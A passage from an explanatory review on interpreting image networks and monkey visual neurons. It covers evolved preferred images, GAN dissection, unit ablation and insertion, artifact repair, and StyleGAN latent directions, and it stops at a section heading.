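The researchers checked the method in a seventh monkey's primary visual cortex, or V1, where the right answer is easier to establish. Neurons there prefer edges at particular orientations, and researchers can measure these preferences independently with striped patterns. The orientations in the relevant part of the evolved pictures had an average correlation of 0.59 with the measured preferences, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the data. XDream, which started from random textures, had therefore recovered a known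 property of these neurons.

Evolved pictures also helped predict responses to new photographs. For several sites, the researchers used fc6 activations to find the ten photographs most similar to the evolved picture, ten of intermediate similarity and the ten least similar. The most similar photographs produced the strongest responses of the three groups, but the evolved pictures produced even stronger ones.

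Several pictures contained a patch of the same shape just right of the centre, which Ponce and colleagues recognized as a fault in the generator. The patch also appeared in some simulated searches on artificial units. Such a fault is easy to spot because very different neurons are unlikely to prefer the same patch in the same place. A fault that appeared for only one neuron would be much harder to notice.

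Another way to work without the brain's own gradient is to train a model to predict a neuron's responses and then follow the model's gradient. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did this with human brain scans. Ponce and colleagues compared this approach with evolving pictures at two sites in one monkey. The evolved pictures produced significantly stronger responses than pictures optimized on the model, though a better model might narrow the gap. The model predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but it overestimated responses to its own optimized pictures and underestimated responses to the evolved ones.

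### Testing XDream on artificial units

A monkey can't look at enough photographs to test whether XDream beats a very large collection. At four pictures a second, the 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet would take about 100 hours without a break. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) therefore tested XDream on artificial units, which can process the whole collection. They gave the search only one number for each picture, as in a brain experiment.

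Each search used 500 generations of 20 pictures, or 10,000 presentations. At four a second, that would take about 42 minutes. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the results were:

| Source of the picture | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 random ImageNet photographs | 30.67 |
| All 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs | 40.55 |
| XDream, after 10,000 presentations | 72.42 |

XDream's pictures gave significantly higher activations than the best ImageNet photographs in 26 of the 28 layers tested across the seven networks described earlier. The exceptions were early layers of two Inception networks, where the pictures did not significantly beat even 10,000 random photographs. With random sampling, the highest activation grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs.

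The researchers then added noise, because a real neuron responds differently each time it receives the same picture. The search received a random spike count from a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, instead of the true activation. If a good picture produces 20 spikes on average, a single count typically differs from that average by four or five. With this much noise, XDream still beat the best ImageNet photograph in two of the five layers tested, and beat 10,000 random photographs in four. Even when a good picture produced only five spikes, XDream beat every ImageNet photograph for about half the units in all but the deepest layer tested.

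Noise also affected which search method worked best. Without noise, two alternatives beat the genetic algorithm in later layers but did worse in earlier ones. One of them estimated a gradient from small changes to the code. With noise, it did worse than the genetic algorithm in every layer and often failed to find a good picture, probably because the effect of a small change is hard to distinguish from random variation. The other, natural evolution strategies, never significantly beat the genetic algorithm when the units were noisy.

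Ten sets of starting codes gave similar final activations, with a standard deviation below 10%. The pictures were similar but not identical. For units in fc6 and the output layer, a picture made from a code halfway between two results gave a lower activation than either of them. These units may have several separate activation peaks, and a single search would find only one of them.

### Two generators for the same neuron

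An evolved picture shows what a neuron prefers among the pictures one generator can draw. To see how much the generator matters, Wang and Ponce ran two searches at the same time for the same recording site in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026). One search used the fc6 generator, which the paper calls DeePSim and which tends to draw textures without whole objects. The other used BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet that draws realistic objects. DeePSim was much better at reconstructing random photographs, whereas BigGAN tended to draw an object whatever the photograph showed.

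Wang and Ponce mixed the pictures from both searches so that any change in the recording would affect both. They replaced the genetic algorithm with a method called CMA-ES, which draws new codes from a normal distribution and adjusts the distribution according to the scores. They recorded from V1, from an intermediate area called V4, and from the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the rear part of the inferior temporal cortex. A search succeeded if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two generations:

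| Area | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's first pictures produced higher firing rates than DeePSim's in all three areas, which left less room for improvement and may have lowered its success rate. But DeePSim also reached higher final rates in V1 and V4, so the starting point doesn't fully explain the difference there. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the final rates were about equal. When both searches succeeded there, BigGAN came close to its final level sooner, after an average of 17.7 generations compared with 22.3 for DeePSim.

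Equally effective pictures could look very different. At one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN a bird-like creature on grass. Both pictures contain a similar curved edge, which forms the creature's neck in the BigGAN picture. This edge is a better candidate for what the neurons respond to than birds, which a researcher might have concluded they prefer from the BigGAN picture alone.

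Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons generally respond to such local features rather than to whole objects, but the measurements support this only modestly. On a scale of visual similarity, the two pictures for one site scored 0.414 on average, and pictures for different sites scored 0.397, a statistically significant but very small difference. Some sites, especially those that mix signals from several neurons, may also respond to unrelated features.

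The two generators differ in design, training, code length and what they draw, and the study did not separate these factors. Wang and Ponce point out that if DeePSim were simply easier to search, it should have had the same advantage in every area, which it did not. The neurons' preferences therefore probably matter, but this doesn't show that the distinction between textures and objects is the reason.

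The researchers also tested whether the BigGAN searches had reached a peak in the firing rate. Starting from the final code, they moved in 10 to 20 directions and recorded the response to pictures along each one. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a curve with a peak, and 12% gave a steady rise or fall. After weaker searches, 25% gave a peak and 36% gave a steady rise or fall. The final picture from a weak search may therefore show only where the search stopped, rather than a peak in the response.

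### What the generator draws by itself

A simpler control is to keep the same generator but shuffle the order of the numbers in the code. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, evolved pictures with the fc6 generator in about 250 experiments on two monkeys, then shuffled each final code. The shuffled code no longer reflects the neurons' preferences, so its picture suggests what the generator tends to produce by itself.

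A labelling network detected animals more often in the evolved pictures and plants more often in the shuffled ones. A leafy texture in an evolved picture is therefore weak evidence that the neurons respond to leaves. The evolved pictures were also simpler. Rose and colleagues measured complexity as the share of an image's wave components needed to reconstruct it, and the median was about 0.16 for evolved pictures, 0.22 to 0.23 for shuffled ones and 0.49 for photographs.

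To compare the evolved pictures with what the monkeys chose to look at, the researchers also showed them 5,223 photographs and cut out the patch where each monkey's gaze first landed. In one monkey, these patches had a median similarity of 0.47 to the evolved pictures and 0.44 to the shuffled ones, which Rose and colleagues interpret as a sign that the neurons encode features relevant to behaviour. But the difference was the same for patches chosen without regard to the photograph's content (0.42 and 0.39). The evolved pictures were more like photographs in general than the shuffled ones were, so these scores are not evidence of a specific link to gaze. The labels are better evidence for a link, because animals were more common both in the evolved pictures and in the patches the monkeys looked at.

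### What carries over to artificial units

Gradient-free search works on any artificial network that returns a unit's activation, even if its weights are secret. When the weights are available, following the gradient is usually more practical. The controls from the brain experiments are useful with either method. Researchers can repeat a search with a second generator, shuffle the final code, or check whether activation falls in every direction away from the result. These controls are easy to run on an artificial unit because it can process millions of pictures.

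Noise is a problem mainly for the brain experiments, because an artificial unit normally gives the same activation whenever it receives the same picture. A neuron's response varies, so its best score in a session may be partly luck. Ponce and colleagues retested one neuron two days later, showing the best picture from each generation 10 to 12 times. Pictures from later generations still produced stronger responses.

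A neuron's response also changes over time, while a unit in an ordinary image classifier gives one activation per picture. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim's pictures produced stronger responses than BigGAN's between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared but weaker ones from 110 milliseconds on, a reversal that a single score for the whole period hides.

Preferences do not carry over reliably between neurons and artificial networks. When Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on artificial networks, DeePSim gave higher activations in every layer they tested, including the output layer that classifies objects. Gradient-based searches gave the same result, so the evolutionary method was not responsible. Rose and colleagues found that pictures evolved for AlexNet units were more complex than those evolved for neurons, with a median of 0.21 on their measure.

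Because researchers don't know the brain's wiring, the evolved pictures also show them only what makes a neuron fire, not what the rest of the brain does with its signal. In an artificial network, they can set a unit to zero and measure the effect on the output, as Bau and colleagues did with the units for ski resorts.

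## Units inside a generator and the objects they draw

Researchers can use a generator to study another network or a brain, but they can also study the generator's own units by reading or changing their activations.

### Single units in the chair generator

*Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks* describes an early test of individual units in a generator that had learned to draw 809 chair models. The researchers set all the units in one layer to zero, switched on one unit chosen at random, and ran the remaining layers to produce an image.

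Activating single units in the first two layers, which process the chair's style separately from the other settings, produced recognizable chairs that hardly differed, except that some had armrests. Units in the next two layers produced images that still resembled chairs but were much less realistic. Units at the start of the convolutional part produced only blurry clouds, and those near the output produced edges.

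A layer with one active unit is far from the network's normal state. The researchers acknowledge that the test gives only a rough idea of what each layer represents, because the network draws a chair by combining many units. They therefore also started from the fourth layer's activations for a complete chair and raised one unit at a time. One unit enlarged the chair, and others moved it upwards, stretched it, rotated it or turned it violet. The code already had settings for these properties, but surprisingly, single units still controlled them separately after four layers.

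Another test helped explain how blurry clouds can combine into a sharp chair. The researchers kept the activations in the centre of an 8-by-8 grid and set the rest to zero, then gradually enlarged that area. The picture was sharp where many neighbouring positions were active and blurry around the edge. Fine detail therefore depends on combinations of neighbouring activations, which can't be seen by testing one activation at a time.

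Some units don't draw anything a person would name. Several feature maps just before the output contained a regular grid pattern, and setting them to zero left fine artifacts on the chair. The researchers think these units cancel the pattern that upconvolution produces.

### Dissecting a generator

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) investigated whether a GAN, which learns without object labels, develops units for particular objects. They dissected Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene.

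The researchers used much the same method as for classifiers, but applied it to pictures that the generator made from random codes. A segmentation network labelled the objects, parts and materials in each picture, and they measured the overlap (IoU) between these areas and each unit's active region. In a generator, a match means that the unit was active where the object later appeared.

The 2018 study used a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept. Every pixel raises two yes-or-no questions: whether the unit's activation there is above the threshold $t$, and whether the pixel belongs to the concept. The researchers chose the threshold that gives the highest value of

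$$\frac{I(t)}{H(t)}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the answer to one question reduces our uncertainty about the other, and $H$ is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both answers. The ratio is 0 if the two answers are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The researchers set the threshold on a separate group of pictures so that it wouldn't fit the test pictures by luck.

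In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used the same rule for generators as for classifiers, so the active area was always the top 1% of positions. This makes the scores in the two studies hard to compare, because the 1% rule keeps scores low for anything that fills much of the picture. A threshold chosen specifically for table objects can mark a much larger area and reach a much higher score.

### Units for tables, sofas and stoves

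Unit 65 in the third layer of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, measured over 1,000 generated pictures. If the unit's active area and the tables were equally large, about half of each would overlap the other. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and the amount of clutter on them, so the unit was not tied to one pattern of pixels. In a living-room generator, unit 37 of the fourth layer matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

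Both units have feature maps of only 8 by 8 values, and each value corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide in the picture, so unit 65 can indicate roughly where a table will be but not the shape of its legs. Later layers must add the outline and surface, which may be why one unit can contribute to such different tables.

Many units can match the same kind of object. In the same layer as unit 65, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room generator's fourth layer, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. The objects that units matched depended on the training photographs. A kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, while a conference-room generator had separate units for a person's head and body.

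### How the units change from layer to layer

Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 hidden layers of the living-room generator. In the first layer, hardly any units matched an object, apart from two that tended to be active near the ceiling. Units for objects and their parts were common in layers 4 to 7. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

Feature map size may partly explain this. The maps in the first layer are too coarse to place most objects, and units near the output can affect only fine detail.

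The kitchen generator in the 2020 study had a similar profile. Layer 5, whose feature maps have 16 by 16 values, had the greatest variety of objects and parts. With a cut-off of 0.04, Bau and colleagues counted 19 units for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours.

In the VGG-16 classifier, by contrast, object variety peaked in the last convolutional layer, whose units matched 51 object classes but only 22 parts. This difference fits the networks' tasks, since a classifier can use whole objects as clues just before it chooses a category, whereas a generator still has to turn an object into pixels after placing it.

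The difference in the balance of objects and parts is harder to interpret because the classifier learned from 365 kinds of scene and the generator only from kitchens, which contain fewer kinds of object. The published figures also count distinct concepts for the classifier but units for the generator. The 1% rule favours small things too, but it is not the whole explanation, because the 2018 study also found many units for parts with its more flexible thresholds.

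StyleGAN seems to divide objects even more finely. It has adjustable numbers called style channels, each of which controls one feature map. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) found separate channels for whether an ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. The researchers examined the ten channels with the most localized effects in each region of the picture and judged that four to ten of them controlled something meaningful, though they call this judgement subjective. Channels with less localized effects may be harder to interpret.

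### Windows without the window unit

A unit can match an object well without being necessary for drawing it. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues compared its activation in 800 generated pictures with large windows, covering more than 5% of the area, and 800 without them. Predicting a large window whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 8.03 was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

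The unit's activation can therefore be used to predict a good deal about the picture before it is generated. But the generator often drew large windows when unit 314 was not active. The researchers suggest that other units can produce windows too, which is plausible given how many units matched tables and sofas. Calling unit 314 "the window unit" would be misleading, and the 78.2% accuracy does not show how much the unit contributes to the windows that appear when it is active.

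### Comparing the labels with people's descriptions

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe all 512 units in the fourth layer of the living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine people looked at the pictures that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted, and described them in one or two words.

| Result | Units |
|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 |
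| At least half of the descriptions used the same word | 201 |
| Of those 201, dissection also gave a label with an IoU above 0.05 | 154 |
| Of those 154, the label was the same word people had used | 104 |
| Of those 154, most raters accepted dissection's label as accurate | 149 |

Most labels that differed from people's words were close to them, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". Another pair was "curtain" and "window", which are different objects but occupy nearly the same place, so a measure of overlap can't easily separate them.

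Raters rejected dissection's label for only five units. For one of these, people had written "sofa" and dissection's label was "ceiling". The 20 pictures people saw, which showed the unit's strongest responses, mostly had sofas in the highlighted areas, but across 1,000 pictures the unit was active on ceilings more often. Dissection's label therefore probably describes the unit's overall behaviour better.

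The 47 units that people could name but dissection could not are a more serious problem. Unit 11, for example, was active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, like those around a widescreen film, but the segmentation network had no label for them. If all 47 count as failures, dissection gave an acceptable label to 149 of 201 units, or 74%. This is close to the 71% of automatic labels that raters accepted for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

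The check covers only the 201 units for which people agreed on a word. They did not agree for the other 311, or 61% of the layer. Some of these units may do something hard to name, and others may contribute to several unrelated things.

### When the label depends on the picture

Some generators receive a category as well as a code, and a unit's label can then change with the category. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020), the category is a cluster of training images, which the generator receives as a cluster number. The researchers dissected a layer of 1,024 units under 20 clusters and found that 663 of them changed the concept they matched. In a comparable generator that received ordinary category labels, 562 units changed.

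The units may still have done the same thing each time. A unit that matches tables in dining rooms has no tables to match in pictures of beaches, so dissection will label it with whatever fits best there. But a label from one kind of picture is unreliable for another.

Labels are also less reliable when the generated pictures are poor, because the segmentation network was trained on photographs. When an older GAN trained on bedrooms produced distorted pictures, the segmentation network mislabeled parts of them as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues reduced such errors by scoring the realism of the pictures that activated each unit most and excluding the units with the lowest scores.

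In the same study, better generators had more units with labels. One improvement to the Progressive GAN gave the discriminator information about how much the pictures in a batch vary. With this change, units matched over 40% more different objects, parts and materials. Normalizing the activations at each position raised the number of units with a match by another 19%. That number also grew as a bedroom generator trained. Better generators may well represent objects more clearly, but their pictures are also easier to segment, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

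### Matching units in generators and classifiers

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) avoided the segmentation network by looking for units in different networks that are active in the same places in an image. They used three GANs and five networks that take in images. Of those five, one had learned from category labels, one from captions and three from images alone.

A GAN generates 1,600 pictures, and each picture then goes into one of the other networks. For every picture $i$ and position $p$, this gives an activation $g(i,p)$ for each generator unit and $d(i,p)$ for each unit in the other network, after the smaller feature map has grown to the size of the larger one. The similarity of two units is their correlation,

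$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,p} \frac{g(i,p)-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\cdot\frac{d(i,p)-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

where $N$ is the number of activations compared, $\mu$ is a unit's average activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A unit whose values are always ten times those of another has a correlation of 1 with it, so differences in scale do not matter. The researchers kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. To find units shared by several networks, they kept the generator units that had a partner in every one, and then grouped those that were active in much the same places.

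This typically left around 50 concepts for each set of pictures. For pictures of the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone. A method without a fixed list of labels can find concepts like these, although a person still has to look at the pictures and name them.

The generator can also help name units. The researchers gave a photograph to one of the image-processing networks and recorded the feature map of a matched unit. They then searched for codes that made the partner unit in the generator produce a similar map. Searches that started from different random codes produced different pictures that shared a feature. One unit was active on a red hat in a photograph, and the generated pictures showed that it represented the colour red, not hats.

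Matched units also helped StyleGAN-XL reconstruct photographs. The researchers searched for the code that best reproduced each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without the added goal of reproducing the matched feature maps. Adding that goal raised the average pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, which means roughly 28% less squared error. This would be unlikely if most of the matches were accidental. But the researchers did not try the same search with poorly matched units, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the quality of the matches.

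The 2023 method failed on diffusion models. The researchers suspected this was because the noisy image each denoising step receives influences the result more than any single unit does. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) did find matches, using diffusion models that make a picture in one step. Their result fits the earlier suspicion but does not confirm it, because they also used newer networks and 50,000 pictures.

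They compared these models with three families of image-processing networks. As the networks grew, the number of matches increased roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many units would give only about three to five times as many matches, so the share of units with a match would fall. Each trend is based on only three to five network sizes, so the exact power is uncertain. The matches are probably not accidental, because untrained networks had very few, and shuffling the positions in one network's activations left only about 20 to 100.

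Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share by assuming that a network has more features to represent than units. The most useful features each get a unit largely to themselves in any network trained on similar data. Other features share units in combinations that differ between networks, so those units have no match in other networks. In line with this, the language model GPT-5.4 judged that matched units in larger networks more often responded to a single thing, while unmatched units did so less often. But those units came from the image-processing networks, so they provide only indirect evidence about the generators.

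A correlation between two units can also be misleading. In one generated picture of a dog with no visible tongue, a matched pair of units, one in StyleGAN-XL and one in an image-processing network, was active where a tongue would normally be. The 2023 researchers suggest that both units respond to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear. In a separate test, they searched for a code that raised the activation of hand-picked units, and the new picture showed a dog with its tongue out. But a new code changes many units at once, so the test doesn't show that the chosen units drew the tongue.

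## Switching a generator's units on and off

A close match between a unit and an object doesn't prove that the unit helps draw the object. A unit that is active wherever trees appear might draw the shadows around them, or later layers might hardly use its output. The generator might also be able to draw the object without the unit, as the kitchen generator often drew windows when unit 314 was not active. Changing only the chosen units while keeping the code the same tests their effect on the picture more directly than searching for a new code.

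### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

In their 2018 study, Bau and colleagues intervened on a generator's units in two ways. Ablation sets the chosen units to zero, as in the tests on the ski-resort classifier, and insertion sets them to a high value. Either can be applied across the whole feature map or at only a few positions.

Let $r_U$ be the activations of the chosen units, $r_{\text{rest}}$ all the other activations in the layer, and $f$ the remaining layers of the generator. The ordinary picture is $f(r_U, r_{\text{rest}})$. The pictures after ablation and insertion are

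$$x_{\text{abl}} = f(0,\ r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_{\text{ins}} = f(k,\ r_{\text{rest}})$$

The vector $k$ contains one high value for each chosen unit, which is the unit's average activation at positions where the object appears. If the units produce trees, the first picture should have fewer trees and the second should have more.

A segmentation network measures the share of pixels $S$ that the object fills, averaged over many pictures. The average causal effect compares the two interventions and divides by the object's usual share:

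$$\delta = \frac{S(x_{\text{ins}}) - S(x_{\text{abl}})}{S(x)}$$

Suppose trees usually fill 20% of the pixels, but 30% after insertion and 5% after ablation. The difference is 25 percentage points, and dividing by 20 gives an effect of 1.25. Ablation contributes 0.75 and insertion 0.5. Dividing by the usual share makes rare objects comparable with common ones. An object that usually fills 2% of the pixels, 3% after insertion and 0.5% after ablation also has an effect of 1.25.

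The measure counts only the object's own pixels. Setting every unit in the layer to zero would probably remove the trees along with everything else, so researchers also have to check what happens to the rest of the picture.

### Finding the units for an object

Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, and there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit $u$ a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the intervention changes it. A partial ablation replaces the activation $r_u$ with $(1-\alpha_u)\,r_u$, and a partial insertion replaces it with $\alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\,r_u$. With an activation of 4, a high value of 10 and a weight of 0.5, ablation gives 2 and insertion gives 7. Because the weights can change gradually, a program can improve them step by step:

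1. Start with weights proportional to each unit's overlap (IoU) with the object, so that the best-matching unit has a weight of 1.
2. Choose positions in generated pictures, half of them where the object is present and half where it is absent but would appear if every unit took its high value.
3. Apply the partial interventions at those positions and measure the causal effect $\delta$.
4. Adjust the weights to lower $-\delta + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert$, and keep each one between 0 and 1.
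5. Repeat with new pictures, then keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero.

The second step matters for rare objects because most positions in a church scene are sky, grass or trees, where a door wouldn't appear whatever the weights were. The penalty $\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert$ favours small interventions. Without it, the program could raise the effect by changing nearly every unit.

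In 2020 the researchers chose units more simply, by taking the 20 with the highest IoU for the object. Those experiments therefore directly test whether units that match an object also help draw it.

### Removing objects

Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units in the fourth layer of a generator of church pictures, choosing the units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 random pictures, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The trees became fewer and smaller, while the buildings stayed the same and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

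Where a tree had covered part of a church, the new picture showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed these hidden details. But the picture alone doesn't establish this, because the 11 layers after the fourth could have filled the gap from the surrounding wall once the tree units were set to zero.

In the 2018 study, the researchers switched off units in a conference-room generator, using a different set of 20 for each of five kinds of object. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from other scenes, and in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference-room tables and chairs. Sometimes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, took the window's place.

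Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if nearly all the training photographs of that kind of room include it. Chairs are part of what makes a room a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. They did not test this hypothesis, for example by training generators on photographs with and without chairs.

Some objects may instead resist removal because more than 20 units contribute to them. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 units matched tables or parts of tables, so ablating 20 would leave 11. Both explanations could be right, since training might use more units for an object that is nearly always present.

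### Adding doors

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues in 2020 took the 20 units in the church generator that best matched doors and set each one to the value it normally exceeds at only 1% of positions. Each position in this layer corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide in the picture.

The same 20 values produced different doors on different buildings, each with a size, style and placement that suited the building. In one case, inserting them enlarged a door that was already there. The surrounding activations must therefore help determine what the door looks like.

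The researchers repeated the insertion at every position in 10,000 pictures and used a segmentation network to count the new door pixels. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. Activations in later layers also changed less when the insertion was in the sky, which suggests that the generator did not draw a door there, rather than that the segmentation network missed it.

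Bau and colleagues also built a painting program that uses these interventions. A brush stroke activates the 20 units for the chosen object, and erasing sets them to zero. When a user painted a dome onto a church, the dome replaced the steeple.

### What later layers do with an inserted door

To trace an insertion through the generator, Bau and colleagues activated the door units at single positions in the fourth layer and measured the change in every later layer. They divided each unit's change by the average size of its activation so that units with large activations would not dominate the result.

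The small change in the fourth layer grew as it passed through the generator and peaked in layer 12. In layer 14, the last before the colours, the effect was larger for insertions near a building than for those near trees or sky. Whether a door appears therefore depends on the later layers as well as on the door units.

Bau and colleagues leave open the question of how the later layers suppress a door in the sky. Activations for sky or trees could cancel the door signal through negative weights, but the researchers did not look for such weights in the experiment.

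### Repairing faulty pictures

Some units are most active in pictures with obvious faults, called artifacts. To find these units, Bau and colleagues went through the 512 units in one layer and looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that activated each unit most. They flagged 20 units in about ten minutes and then switched them off.

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of photographs. An Inception classifier processes both sets, and a program records activations from a late layer. If $m$ is the average of these activations and $C$ their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together, then

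$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_{\text{real}} + C_{\text{gen}} - 2\,(C_{\text{real}}C_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score means that the two sets are more alike. FID says nothing about any single picture, so the researchers also asked people which version of a picture looked more realistic and collected 20,000 answers.

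| Pictures | FID | How often people preferred them to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The control with random units shows that the improvement depends on which units the researchers ablate. However, the FID scores come from 10,000 pictures chosen because they strongly activated the artifact units. These are some of the generator's worst pictures, so the repair probably improves its ordinary output less.

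Bau and colleagues also automated the search. For each unit, they calculated the FID of the 10,000 pictures, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 that people had flagged.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), Tousi, Jeong and colleagues tested this automatic method on three Progressive GANs and found that it made faulty faces worse. Their own method uses a classifier trained on 2,000 pictures that people had labelled normal or faulty. A heat map shows which parts of a picture led the classifier to call it faulty, and each unit's score is its average overlap with those parts.

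| FID of 1,000 pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pictures, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap the faults ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units that overlap the faults weakened in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, unchanged | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

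Several units often contributed to the same fault. To remove one kind of faulty texture from images of churches, the researchers had to pick out 15 units by hand. Ablating more units removed more faults but also damaged good trees and buildings. In the most successful version, they therefore weakened the units in the first six layers instead of setting them to zero, and weakened those with the highest overlap scores the most.

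People judged about half of the corrected pictures to be normal, and most of the others had improved. But the correction sometimes also removed a person's glasses or changed the angle of the face. Units that overlap a fault may also help draw features worth keeping.

In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) found a similar trade-off in StyleGAN2, an improved version of StyleGAN. For each position in a unit's feature map, they measured how often the activation was above zero across 30,000 random codes. They then set different groups of activations to zero in three early layers, using 1,300 face images that people had labelled as faulty.

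Removing the activations that were positive for at most 30% of codes lowered the FID from 48.9 to 29.6. Removing those that were positive for more than 70% of codes destroyed the faces and raised the FID to 155.1. But a small fall in FID is weak evidence that researchers have found the right activations, because removing a random 30% of the active values in the first layer alone also lowered it, to 43.5.

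The rarely positive activations also seem to add variety. Choi and colleagues compared the 2,000 pictures with the fewest such activations and the 2,000 with the most. The first group scored higher on realism (0.91 against 0.76) but much lower on variety (0.22 against 0.48). Removing these activations may therefore improve realism partly by making pictures more ordinary.

### Style channels

StyleGAN allows a gentler intervention than forcing activations to a fixed value. It turns the random code into a second code of 512 numbers, called $w$. Each layer uses $w$ to compute its style channels, which turn its feature maps up or down.

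*StyleSpace Analysis* measured how closely single numbers in each of these representations correspond to single attributes of a face, such as gray hair or lipstick. It used two scores, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high if each number carries information about at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number.

| Numbers tested | Disentanglement | Completeness |
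|---|---|---|
| The random code | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| The second code, $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 |

These scores measure how well the numbers predict attributes, so, like a match between a unit and an object, they don't show what the channels do. To find out, the researchers calculated how each picture would change if one channel changed slightly. In a generator of faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that control feature maps (31%) mainly affected a single region, such as hair or clothes, compared with 15% in a generator of cars and 8% in one of bedrooms. Results for faces may therefore not carry over to scenes with many objects.

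The researchers then looked for channels that control a particular attribute. They ranked the channels by how consistently their values differed from the average in pictures with that attribute, and changed the top 30 to see the effects. For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute without obvious side effects, and for 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel did.

The other ten attributes included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". No single channel made a face look younger, although separate channels controlled wrinkles, glasses and gray hair. The search by region had already found a suitable channel for each of two of the ten, both concerning eyebrows, so at least 18 attributes actually have a single channel that can control them.

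### Directions across many units

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for useful combinations of numbers instead of single ones. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most among those remaining, and so on. They applied it to a million random examples of StyleGAN's second code. If $v$ is one of these directions, they edit a picture by changing its code to

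$$w' = w + c\,v$$

where $c$ sets the size of the change. BigGAN has no such second code, so they analysed the activations in its first layer and then calculated which change to the random code would produce each direction.

The method needs no labels, but a person has to look at the results and name them. In every generator the researchers tried, only the first 20 or so directions, which have the most variation, changed the layout or viewpoint. In a generator of cats, they fixed the position along the first eight directions and randomized the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat and background changed. Fixing eight random directions did not have this effect.

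A direction often changed several things at once. One turned the head and also altered how masculine or feminine the face looked. When the researchers applied it only to the first three layers, it mostly turned the head. Other combinations persisted, probably because they are common in the training photographs. For example, making a car sportier also put it on an open road.

The effect of an edit depended on the rest of the picture, as it did with the doors. A direction that added wrinkles to adult faces did almost nothing to a child's face. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) also found that a GANSpace edit can make many changes at once. It separated these changes better with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

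### Whether single units or directions give better control

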